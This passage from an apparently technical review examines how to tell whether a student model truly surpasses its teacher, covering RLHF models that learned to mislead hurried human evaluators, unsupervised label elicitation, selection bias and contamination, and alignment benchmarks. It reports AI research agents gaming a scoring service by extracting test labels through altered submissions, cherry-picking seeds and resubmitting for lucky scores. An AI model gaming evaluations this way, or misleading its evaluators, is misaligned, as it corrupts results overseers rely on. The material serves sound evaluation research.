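Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
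|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. The trained models wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the student evaluators' few simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though it often failed the first test an evaluator ran.

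#### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented these results as a consequence of normal training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of their code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the setup had left the model little chance to learn correct answers. The training program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

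Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two cases. In programming, about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and the reviewers would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

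The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They argue that many companies shorten their training texts, and that withholding the story simulates a person who has no time to read it. These conditions may be realistic, but the 2024 paper did not describe them, so readers thought the result was more general than it was.

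The dispute is about why the models became misleading, and it doesn't affect the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. Approval from hurried evaluators can therefore rise even when accuracy doesn't, and the same people can't detect this by looking harder. In the programming task, they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more errors.

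### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* takes human judgment out of the labelling. The paper introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples itself and then trains on those labels. It looks for labels that fit together:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, computes the model's probability for that label given all the others, and sums the logarithms of these probabilities. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as rating reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. The weight α usually starts at 50.

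This example uses four claims: A is better than B, B is better than A, C is better than D, and D is better than C. With invented probabilities, three ways of labelling them would score as follows.

| Labels | Probability of each label given the rest | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim in each pair, matching an idea the model knows | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
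| One true claim in each pair, matching no clear idea | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All four "true" | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders.) The absurd third labelling scores highest because "true" is easy to predict when every other label is "true". ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly. It starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any conflict this creates, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

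No term in the formula measures whether labels are correct, so labels that consistently followed a popular misconception could score as well as correct ones. Any claim that ICM exceeds human supervision therefore depends on the test labels, which differ from task to task. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Comparison labels | Source of the test labels |
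|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | correct labels: 78.1% | known solutions, with an AI check of the steps |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 81.9% | correct labels: 92.0% | the dataset's answers |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | one person's label per example: 65.5% | majority of four people |
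| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | correct labels: 80.5% | the authors' own statements |

#### What beating human labels means

The Alpaca result is the closest to alignment training. The model trained on ICM's labels scored 2.5 points higher than the model trained on single human labels. But people also supplied the test labels, so the result shows that the ICM-trained model is better at predicting the majority label of four people. A model could achieve this just by avoiding individual annotators' random mistakes, and it could not get credit for seeing something all four people had missed. To find out whether the advantage comes from better judgment or less noise, a developer could train another model on majority labels and compare it with the ICM-trained model. It would also help to know how often a fifth person agrees with the majority, since 68% may be above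 or below that rate.

The blog task gives clearer evidence of surpassing people. Bloggers had stated their own gender, so the test labels did not depend on anyone's ability to guess it. Five recruited readers were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, and the ICM-trained model was right on about 80%. The margin of error on 100 pairs is roughly 10 points, too small to explain the difference. The readers were experienced but had no special training in identifying authors, so the model beat capable amateurs. It also scored almost the same as a model trained on correct labels, which suggests that pretraining had already taught it the skill.

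The researchers write that the early results "seemed clearly too good to be true". They repeated the experiment on different datasets and copied the examples into a new file without the labels before running the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with a different model and separately written code. These checks make it unlikely that correct labels were used in training by mistake. Pretraining leakage is harder to exclude because the team couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data. They point out that untrained Llama models scored close to chance on the first three tasks.

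"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests ICM on a task it was bound to fail, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, and the model wasn't told this. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's learned idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. ICM can bring out a concept the model already has, but a developer who means something unusual by "honest" or "harmless" would still have to explain it and check that the model had understood.

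#### An assistant graded by another model

In one experiment, the team used a version of ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's own human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and the second did better on mathematics and code.

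The grader was a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, from the same company. A higher safety score therefore means that the replies were closer to the kind that reward model scores highly, which could reflect better conduct or a shared bias.

The team also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known preferred answers. Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average when trained on 5,000 human labels than on ICM's labels. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 6% on average. These results support using ICM when good human labels are scarce, but they don't show that it surpasses a large set of carefully collected ones.

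### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

ICM was tested on convenient tasks, in which correctness was probably the pattern that stood out most to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without this and other conveniences. They tested several methods that use no labels for the task, and some that learn from labels on a much easier task. They did not test ICM itself, but used bootstrapping as a substitute that needs less compute. In bootstrapping, the model labels examples, these are added to its next prompt as solved examples, and the process repeats.

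In one experiment, each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. The researchers think that agreement with a person is more noticeable to the model than punctuation or grammar.

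Another dataset contained public statements, including some by politicians, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. A developer who trained an honesty monitor this way could end up with a detector of political views, and its answers would look consistent.

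Most methods were also poor at picking out malicious computer commands when 99% or all of the training examples were safe ones. Only the method that had learned from labelled comparisons of numbers did well, and only with the larger of two Llama models, where it ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time. With the smaller model, it did so 67% of the time.

The last challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the mathematics. Equal confidence on both kinds of claim would give 50%, and no method reached 60%, even though some distinguished right from wrong solutions well. This matters for alignment because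 questions about harm and fairness often resemble the political claims more than the mathematics.

Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Some of the datasets are artificial, and the results may not apply to ICM, which also checks for contradictions. But the failures would be hard for developers to notice, because they would most want such methods where no correct labels exist. The researchers could see the errors only because they had kept labels for testing.

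### Confident errors where the teacher is unsure

A weak teacher is least able to catch a student's mistakes on questions where it has no clear view. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) counts such mistakes in Llama models trained on a weaker model's choices between pairs of replies, using people's recorded preferences as the standard. It scores each model's confidence in the reply people preferred from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

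The researchers define blind-spot deception as the share of the student's errors where its confidence in the preferred reply is below 0.25 while the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Despite its name, the measure does not include intent. They calculated it for four combinations of training methods on two datasets. It ranged from 0.2%, when both models were trained to imitate preferred replies, to 45.7%, when both were trained by reinforcement learning. Both figures came from the same dataset. On the other dataset, the highest figure was 16.2%, for a student trained by reinforcement learning and a teacher trained by imitation.

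Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the student's confidence scores as an early warning, because it rose with blind-spot deception across the eight settings (a rank correlation of 0.93). Part of the correlation follows from the definition of blind-spot deception. The standard deviation of the student's confidence was about 0.12 in the setting with 0.2% deception and about 0.30 in the setting with 45.7%. If the scores in the first setting centred on 0.5, very few could fall below 0.25, whether the student was right or wrong. The warning would be more informative if it predicted how often the student's confident answers are wrong.

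A developer can still use the student's and teacher's confidence to decide which questions experts should check. When the two disagree, experts should check a larger share of the questions where the student is confident and the teacher is unsure, because the teacher's labels are least reliable there. The developer then has to weight each group of questions by its true size when estimating the student's overall lead, or the extra checks will bias the estimate.

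## Ruling out repeated testing, leaked answers and chance

A developer with reliable correct answers can still get a misleading score by testing against them too often. Training a student involves many choices, including the method, the checkpoint and the random seed (a number that determines the chance events in training or testing). If the developer scores every version on the same test and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high, even when no version is better than the others.

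### The best of many equal methods

Suppose a developer tries 150 methods, and each produces a student with a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be, on average, 2.65 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 75.3%. If the teacher's accuracy is also 70%, the student with that score will seem to have surpassed it by about 5.3 points.

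| Equally good methods tried | Average excess in the best score (standard error of 2 points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |

The first few tries produce most of the excess. A larger test helps more than a shorter search, because four times as many questions halve both the standard error and the excess. An ordinary significance test gives no protection if it treats the winner as the only method tried. In that case, a lead of 2.65 standard errors over a fixed 70% has a p-value below 0.01.

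The calculation assumes independent errors. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, which reduces the excess. If they share half of the variance in their errors, the excess falls from 5.3 to 3.7 points.

Usually some methods really are better than others, and the winner's lead over the average method is then partly real:

real share of the lead = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of measurement error)

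If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors have one of 2, one-fifth of a top method's lead over the average is real. The best of 150 methods would score about 5.9 points above the average, but only 1.2 of those points would be real.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers then tested the final instructions on 600 questions that the loop had not used. When the loop selected rewrites using 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

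Apparent gains were most misleading in loops that started from an already good instruction. With 16 questions, these gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

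### Nine AI agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes a much larger search. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The measure of success was PGR, the fraction of the gap between the teacher and the strong ceiling that the student closes.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The team prepared three tasks, each with two possible labels. Each task also had an out-of-distribution test, with questions that differed from the training questions in source or difficulty.

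| Task | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | problems from DAPO-Math-17K | problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | easy to medium problems from TACO | harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, at a cost of roughly $18,000. They could invent methods, run experiments, and share findings and code, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

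The comparison between people and agents is uneven, since two people working eight hours a day for a week have 112 hours, and these two were tuning existing methods. The result shows what a large amount of cheap research time can achieve on this task, but it does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. Giving each agent a different starting direction also mattered, even though the directions were vague, such as reweighting the data. In a second run without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human PGR.

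#### Access to the scores

The agents had no correct labels for the training or test questions, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and get back the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore the best score from a long search.

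Luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. Suppose the strong ceiling is 20 points above the teacher and the student's accuracy has a standard error of 1 point. The PGR then has a standard error of 0.05, and the best of 1,000 equally good methods would score about 0.16 too high on average. That is far less than the gain of 0.74, but it is more than the gap between 0.97 and another method's 0.93, so that gap is not evidence that one method is better. The calculation does not cover agents that use the scores to learn the answers, which some agents did.

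#### The shortcuts

Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Others altered their predictions and used the changes in score to work out the labels of the test questions they were least sure about.

On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the programming task, an agent grouped the programs by the model that had written them and found which models' programs were more often correct. Agents also ran the programs to see whether they worked. This produces accurate labels, but the resulting PGR doesn't measure learning from a weak teacher.

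None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the offending entries, but that protects the result only against the shortcuts they noticed. The result has further protection because Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat task, where they had found shortcuts harder to exploit.

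The out-of-distribution tests did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and programming, because the patterns those shortcuts relied on were still present. An AIME problem may be new to the student, but the most common answer to it is still likely to be right. Different questions expose a shortcut only if they break the pattern it relies on. The scoring service also included out-of-distribution questions, so the agents could select methods that did well on them.

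#### Moving the methods to other tasks

The team then applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied heavily on judgments the strong model made before training, and these were much weaker for programs.

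These results are better evidence of a real improvement than the 0.97, because the agents had developed both methods on another task. Some selection remains, because someone adjusted the settings for the new tasks. The teacher and student were also the same two small models as before.

#### The trial with Sonnet 4

The method was less successful in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 that used Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates where the weak teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects them. In this trial, those preferences were too weak to correct much.

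Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. This is plausible, since some models judge better after reasoning, but the team had not tested it. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, which would explain the failure equally well. Repeating the trial with a better way of asking, chosen in advance, would help decide between the explanations. Either way, a method that needs good judgments from the strong model is least useful where those judgments are hard to obtain, as the second method's failure on programs showed.

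It is also unclear which method failed. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If they are right, the 0.97 method was never tried in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production", which is too strong a conclusion from one trial of one method. But until a method works in production, the study supports a claim only about two small models, not about the systems Anthropic deploys.

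### Leaked answers and newer exams

A student can also score too high because its training data contained the test questions (contamination). To avoid this, phi-4's developers tested it on competitions held after they had collected the training data. For models already released, anyone can check for contamination by comparing results on an older exam with results on a newer one.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many published models in one standard setup, running each model ten times on each AIME exam. The table shows how many points four of these models gained over their starting models.

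| Model | How it was trained | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| OpenThinker 7B | imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning | +18.2 | +18.7 |

OpenThinker and DeepScaleR improved about equally on both exams, so their gains do not depend on the older questions. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on the older exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to it. The comparison cannot show whether the answers had leaked or the developers had tested on that exam too often.

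The drop could also be harmless. Each exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from a model that scored 20.7% on the 2024 exam and 8.7% on the 2025 one, so the newer exam may have contained fewer problems they could solve. A developer who sees such a drop should look for a larger set of new questions before blaming leakage.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, recommend treating scores on contaminated tests as a measure of memorisation, not as evidence of reasoning. In their retests, several widely cited gains became much smaller or disappeared once both models had the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the dataset.

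### Chance in testing

Some published gains disappear when researchers repeat the test. The developers of Open-RS, three models trained by reinforcement learning, reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. In a retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for their starting model. The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across single runs, so one lucky run could look like real progress. Random seeds may not fully explain the reported gains, because the original tests also used different settings. Changing the type of computer also shifted one Open-RS model's score by up to 8 points.

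Sometimes the reported starting score was too low. Chandak and colleagues found that several trained models in the papers they reviewed scored below what other groups had measured for the same models before training.

Claims about individual questions are even more vulnerable to chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0, which should give the same answer each time. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so the model seemed to have forgotten some and learned others. Most of these changes came from the way servers process several requests together. In a separate check, sending one request at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

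Developers sometimes say that training taught a student to solve problems it could not solve before. Xu and colleagues tested this claim on AIME problems, with 128 attempts at each. In one comparison, the untrained model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems, then solved 7 of them at least once in a second round. Over 110 such comparisons, it newly solved 17.6% of the problems it had missed. Students trained on their own answers newly solved 17 to 36%, which overlaps with the untrained model's range. Students distilled from a stronger teacher newly solved 55 to 67%, well above anything the untrained model did by chance.

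The control takes little extra work, because a study that compares several training methods usually tests the starting model once for each method. The differences between those tests show how much results change by chance when the model stays the same. One such comparison is not enough, because the amount of chance variation differs from one pair of tests to the next.

#### Paired intervals

The student and teacher normally answer the same questions, and the confidence interval for the difference between their scores should account for this. Suppose the student scores 73% and the teacher 70% on 1,000 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.0 to +7.0, which includes zero.

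Now suppose that only the student is right on 90 questions and only the teacher is right on 60. On the other 850, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions add nothing to the gap:

standard error = √(90 + 60 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.2 percentage points

The interval for the same 3-point lead now runs from +0.6 to +5.4. Pairing cannot correct for selection, so the developer has to choose the student before calculating this interval.

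### Chance in training

A paired interval measures the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not the chance that another training run with the same method would produce a worse student. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a misleading result from a single training seed. Adding training examples seemed to reduce a model's errors steadily, from 49 to 35 per 1,000 test items, and the 95% interval for one of the steps excluded zero. With new seeds, the average was about 40 errors at every training-set size.

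Whether a developer needs several training runs with different seeds depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether one finished model beats its teacher can test that model alone. Anyone who claims that a training method produces students better than their teachers has to train several students. If the standard error from the test questions is 1.2 points and retraining changes the score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard error is √(1.2² + 3²) = 3.2 points with one training run and √(1.2² + 3²/5) = 1.8 points with five.

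Retraining a large model several times may cost too much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a cheaper estimate, based on how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. This shows how unstable the score is near the end of training, but a run that went badly from the start could still end with a steady score.

More runs can also confirm a gain that one run could not. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), students trained only on examples with written reasoning scored 6.3 points higher in a single comparison, but that difference was within the noise. Across 15 runs, the advantage was 6.9 points, with a p-value of 0.0008. Part of this advantage arose because the other students more often failed to write the answer line that the test required.

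### Keeping a test unused

The best protection against repeated testing is a test that the developer runs only once, after choosing the student. A developer who used an automated search needs new datasets as well as new questions, because the agents' shortcuts still worked when the questions changed.

If there are too few questions for a separate final test, the developer can split them repeatedly, each time using one part to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of this method on prompts for university-level mathematics questions. For prompts found by random search, reporting the winner's score gave a figure 3.1 points too high on average. This approach correctly judged whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for the new method.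 Both were judged against a standard that used the new method's own way of weighting candidates, which gave that method an advantage.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the agents' shortcuts only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still found the same shortcuts. In the earlier example, even ten tries inflate the best score by 3.1 points. In Anthropic's follow-up study of August 2026, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Withholding the final test's scores until the search is over avoids both problems.

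*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) notes that studies of ImageNet, a set of labelled images, and of competitions on the Kaggle website found that reusing a test caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. An agent that deliberately extracts test labels is closer to the worst case, so those findings offer little reassurance about automated research.

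A developer should also keep a record of every attempt, including failed runs and discarded seeds. Readers can then work out how large a lead the search would have produced by luck, which they cannot do from the winning score alone. Automated agents can easily log everything they try. Published work still often lacks basic checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of self-improving AI systems and found that 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection, while only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole improvement process.

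## Showing that a student is better aligned than its teacher

A student that beats its teacher on an unused mathematics test is better at mathematics, whatever produced the gain. Better alignment is harder to show because developers want good conduct to continue in situations they haven't tested, so they need to know why a score rose. A student's alignment score can rise because it lacks the skill to do more harm, refuses more, recognises the test, or has learned what one benchmark rewards, even if it would behave no better in real use.

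Alignment also has no single scale. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was about 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but very weak. A student can therefore easily flatter less than its teacher but cheat more at code, so anyone who claims it is "better aligned" should name the behaviour.

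### Honesty and accuracy

A model is honest if it says what it believes, and accurate if what it says is true. The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy. The model is first prompted neutrally to find out what it believes, then prompted again under pressure, and it is counted as lying if the second answer contradicts the first. For example, a model might answer a neutral question by naming Canberra as the capital of Australia, then say Sydney when a user offers a tip for that answer.

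Suppose a teacher and its student each answer 100 questions this way. For simplicity, assume that pressure affects right and wrong beliefs equally and that any answer contradicting the model's belief is false.

| | Beliefs that are true | Answers under pressure that match the belief | True answers under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| Student | 60 | 95% | 57 |

The teacher gives more true answers, but the student is more honest. A test of factual accuracy would rank the teacher first, so it can't support or refute a claim about honesty.

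A model can score higher on honesty by giving vague answers to neutral questions, because it then states no belief that it could later contradict. It looks more honest but tells people less. A developer should therefore report how often each model states a clear belief, and compare the student and teacher on questions where both do.

### Harmless for lack of ability

How often a model causes harm depends on how often it tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose a teacher attempts something harmful in 10% of tests and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, for a harm rate of 8%. Its smaller student attempts harm in 20% of tests but succeeds in only 20% of those attempts, for a rate of 4%. The student causes less harm only because it fails more often, and it would cause more harm than the teacher if it succeeded as often.

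Developers can count attempts as well as outcomes to detect a student that tries to cause harm but fails. They can also give both models a harmless task that requires the same skills. If the student fails that too, its failure to complete the harmful version is weak evidence of good intentions.

The problem also affects judgments about the most advanced models. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

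Greater ability can also raise an alignment score. A student that knows more medicine will give less dangerous medical advice even if it is no more careful than its teacher. An evaluation therefore needs to measure ability as well as alignment, whichever model is more capable.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to improve alignment scores automatically. For each of ten failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce the failure in an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions.

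The agents were not allowed to train the models on text from Claude or any larger model. About three-quarters of their methods used the model's own answers. These students therefore had no separate teacher to surpass, and the results compare each model with itself before training.

On each benchmark, the measure of success was the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

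Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% | choices in text adventure games |
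| Deception: saying under pressure what it knows is false | 82% | new situations that reward deceiving |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions planted in a document or tool output | 79% | an agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks: helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | a new family of disguises |
| Social bias: letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | scenes with two people, new occupations |
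| Privacy violation: revealing or misusing personal information | 57% | European data protection law |
| Power seeking: harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | 41% | new text adventure games |
| Hallucination: claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% | checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty: confident answers where it doesn't know | 39% | science questions |
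| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | false premises and repeated pushback |

#### Hidden tests and audits

The agents never learned which hidden test the researchers would use. On all ten hidden tests, the method with the best benchmark score beat the untrained model. The gains also held when the researchers applied their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents had therefore found methods that work beyond a particular benchmark or model.

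However, the hidden tests were deliberately similar to the visible ones. For instance, a test for deception had to involve lying under pressure, because a fix for that behaviour might not stop a model from lying when instructed to. The results support claims about ten specific behaviours, not about honesty or safety in general.

A narrow fix can also score well on a single hidden test. In a separate experiment, agents saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden test. But on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

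The strongest check was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge then grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to pick which leading methods to audit, so the methods had not been selected for their audit scores. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and length of conversation.

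The improvement varied greatly between prompt injection and deception. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales are not strictly comparable, because audit scores reflect a model's worst moment, but the 82% alone would lead a reader to expect a far more honest model than the audit showed.

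Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better audits either. A deception method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, no worse than the winner. One from the bottom scored 8.1, significantly worse than no training, despite a positive benchmark score.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge. Any bias the judge has toward related models matters less here, because it compared two versions of the same non-Claude model. Still, the Claude agents that designed the training and the Claude judge may make the same mistakes about what counts as good conduct. Having people grade a sample of the conversations would test this.

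#### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had at least a year of experience in AI safety and up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on each of those seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. This matters especially with a geometric mean, because an idea that improves four benchmarks but misses the fifth scores zero, and only the agents could see this and fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

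Anthropic's summary of the study makes the gap look even larger. Its chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the agents' figure averages the final results of several long searches, while the human figure averages six single attempts. In the same summary, the agents' best deception method is only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between agents and people as a direct contest. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that the agents' advantage came largely from easy trial and error. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas too, or compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals.

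### Showing that nothing important got worse

The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced scores on three ability tests: MMLU, school mathematics problems and the instruction-following test IFEval. They counted a drop as significant only if the 95% interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

All ten reported methods passed Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability, even though IFEval scores fell for every one. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it rules out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

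To see why the rule is so weak, suppose the untrained model follows all the instructions in 70% of 200 prompts and the trained model does so in 60%.

- The separate intervals run from 63.6% to 76.4% and from 53.2% to 66.8%. They overlap, so the method passes.
- The interval for the difference runs from −19.3 to −0.7 points. It excludes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds a loss.

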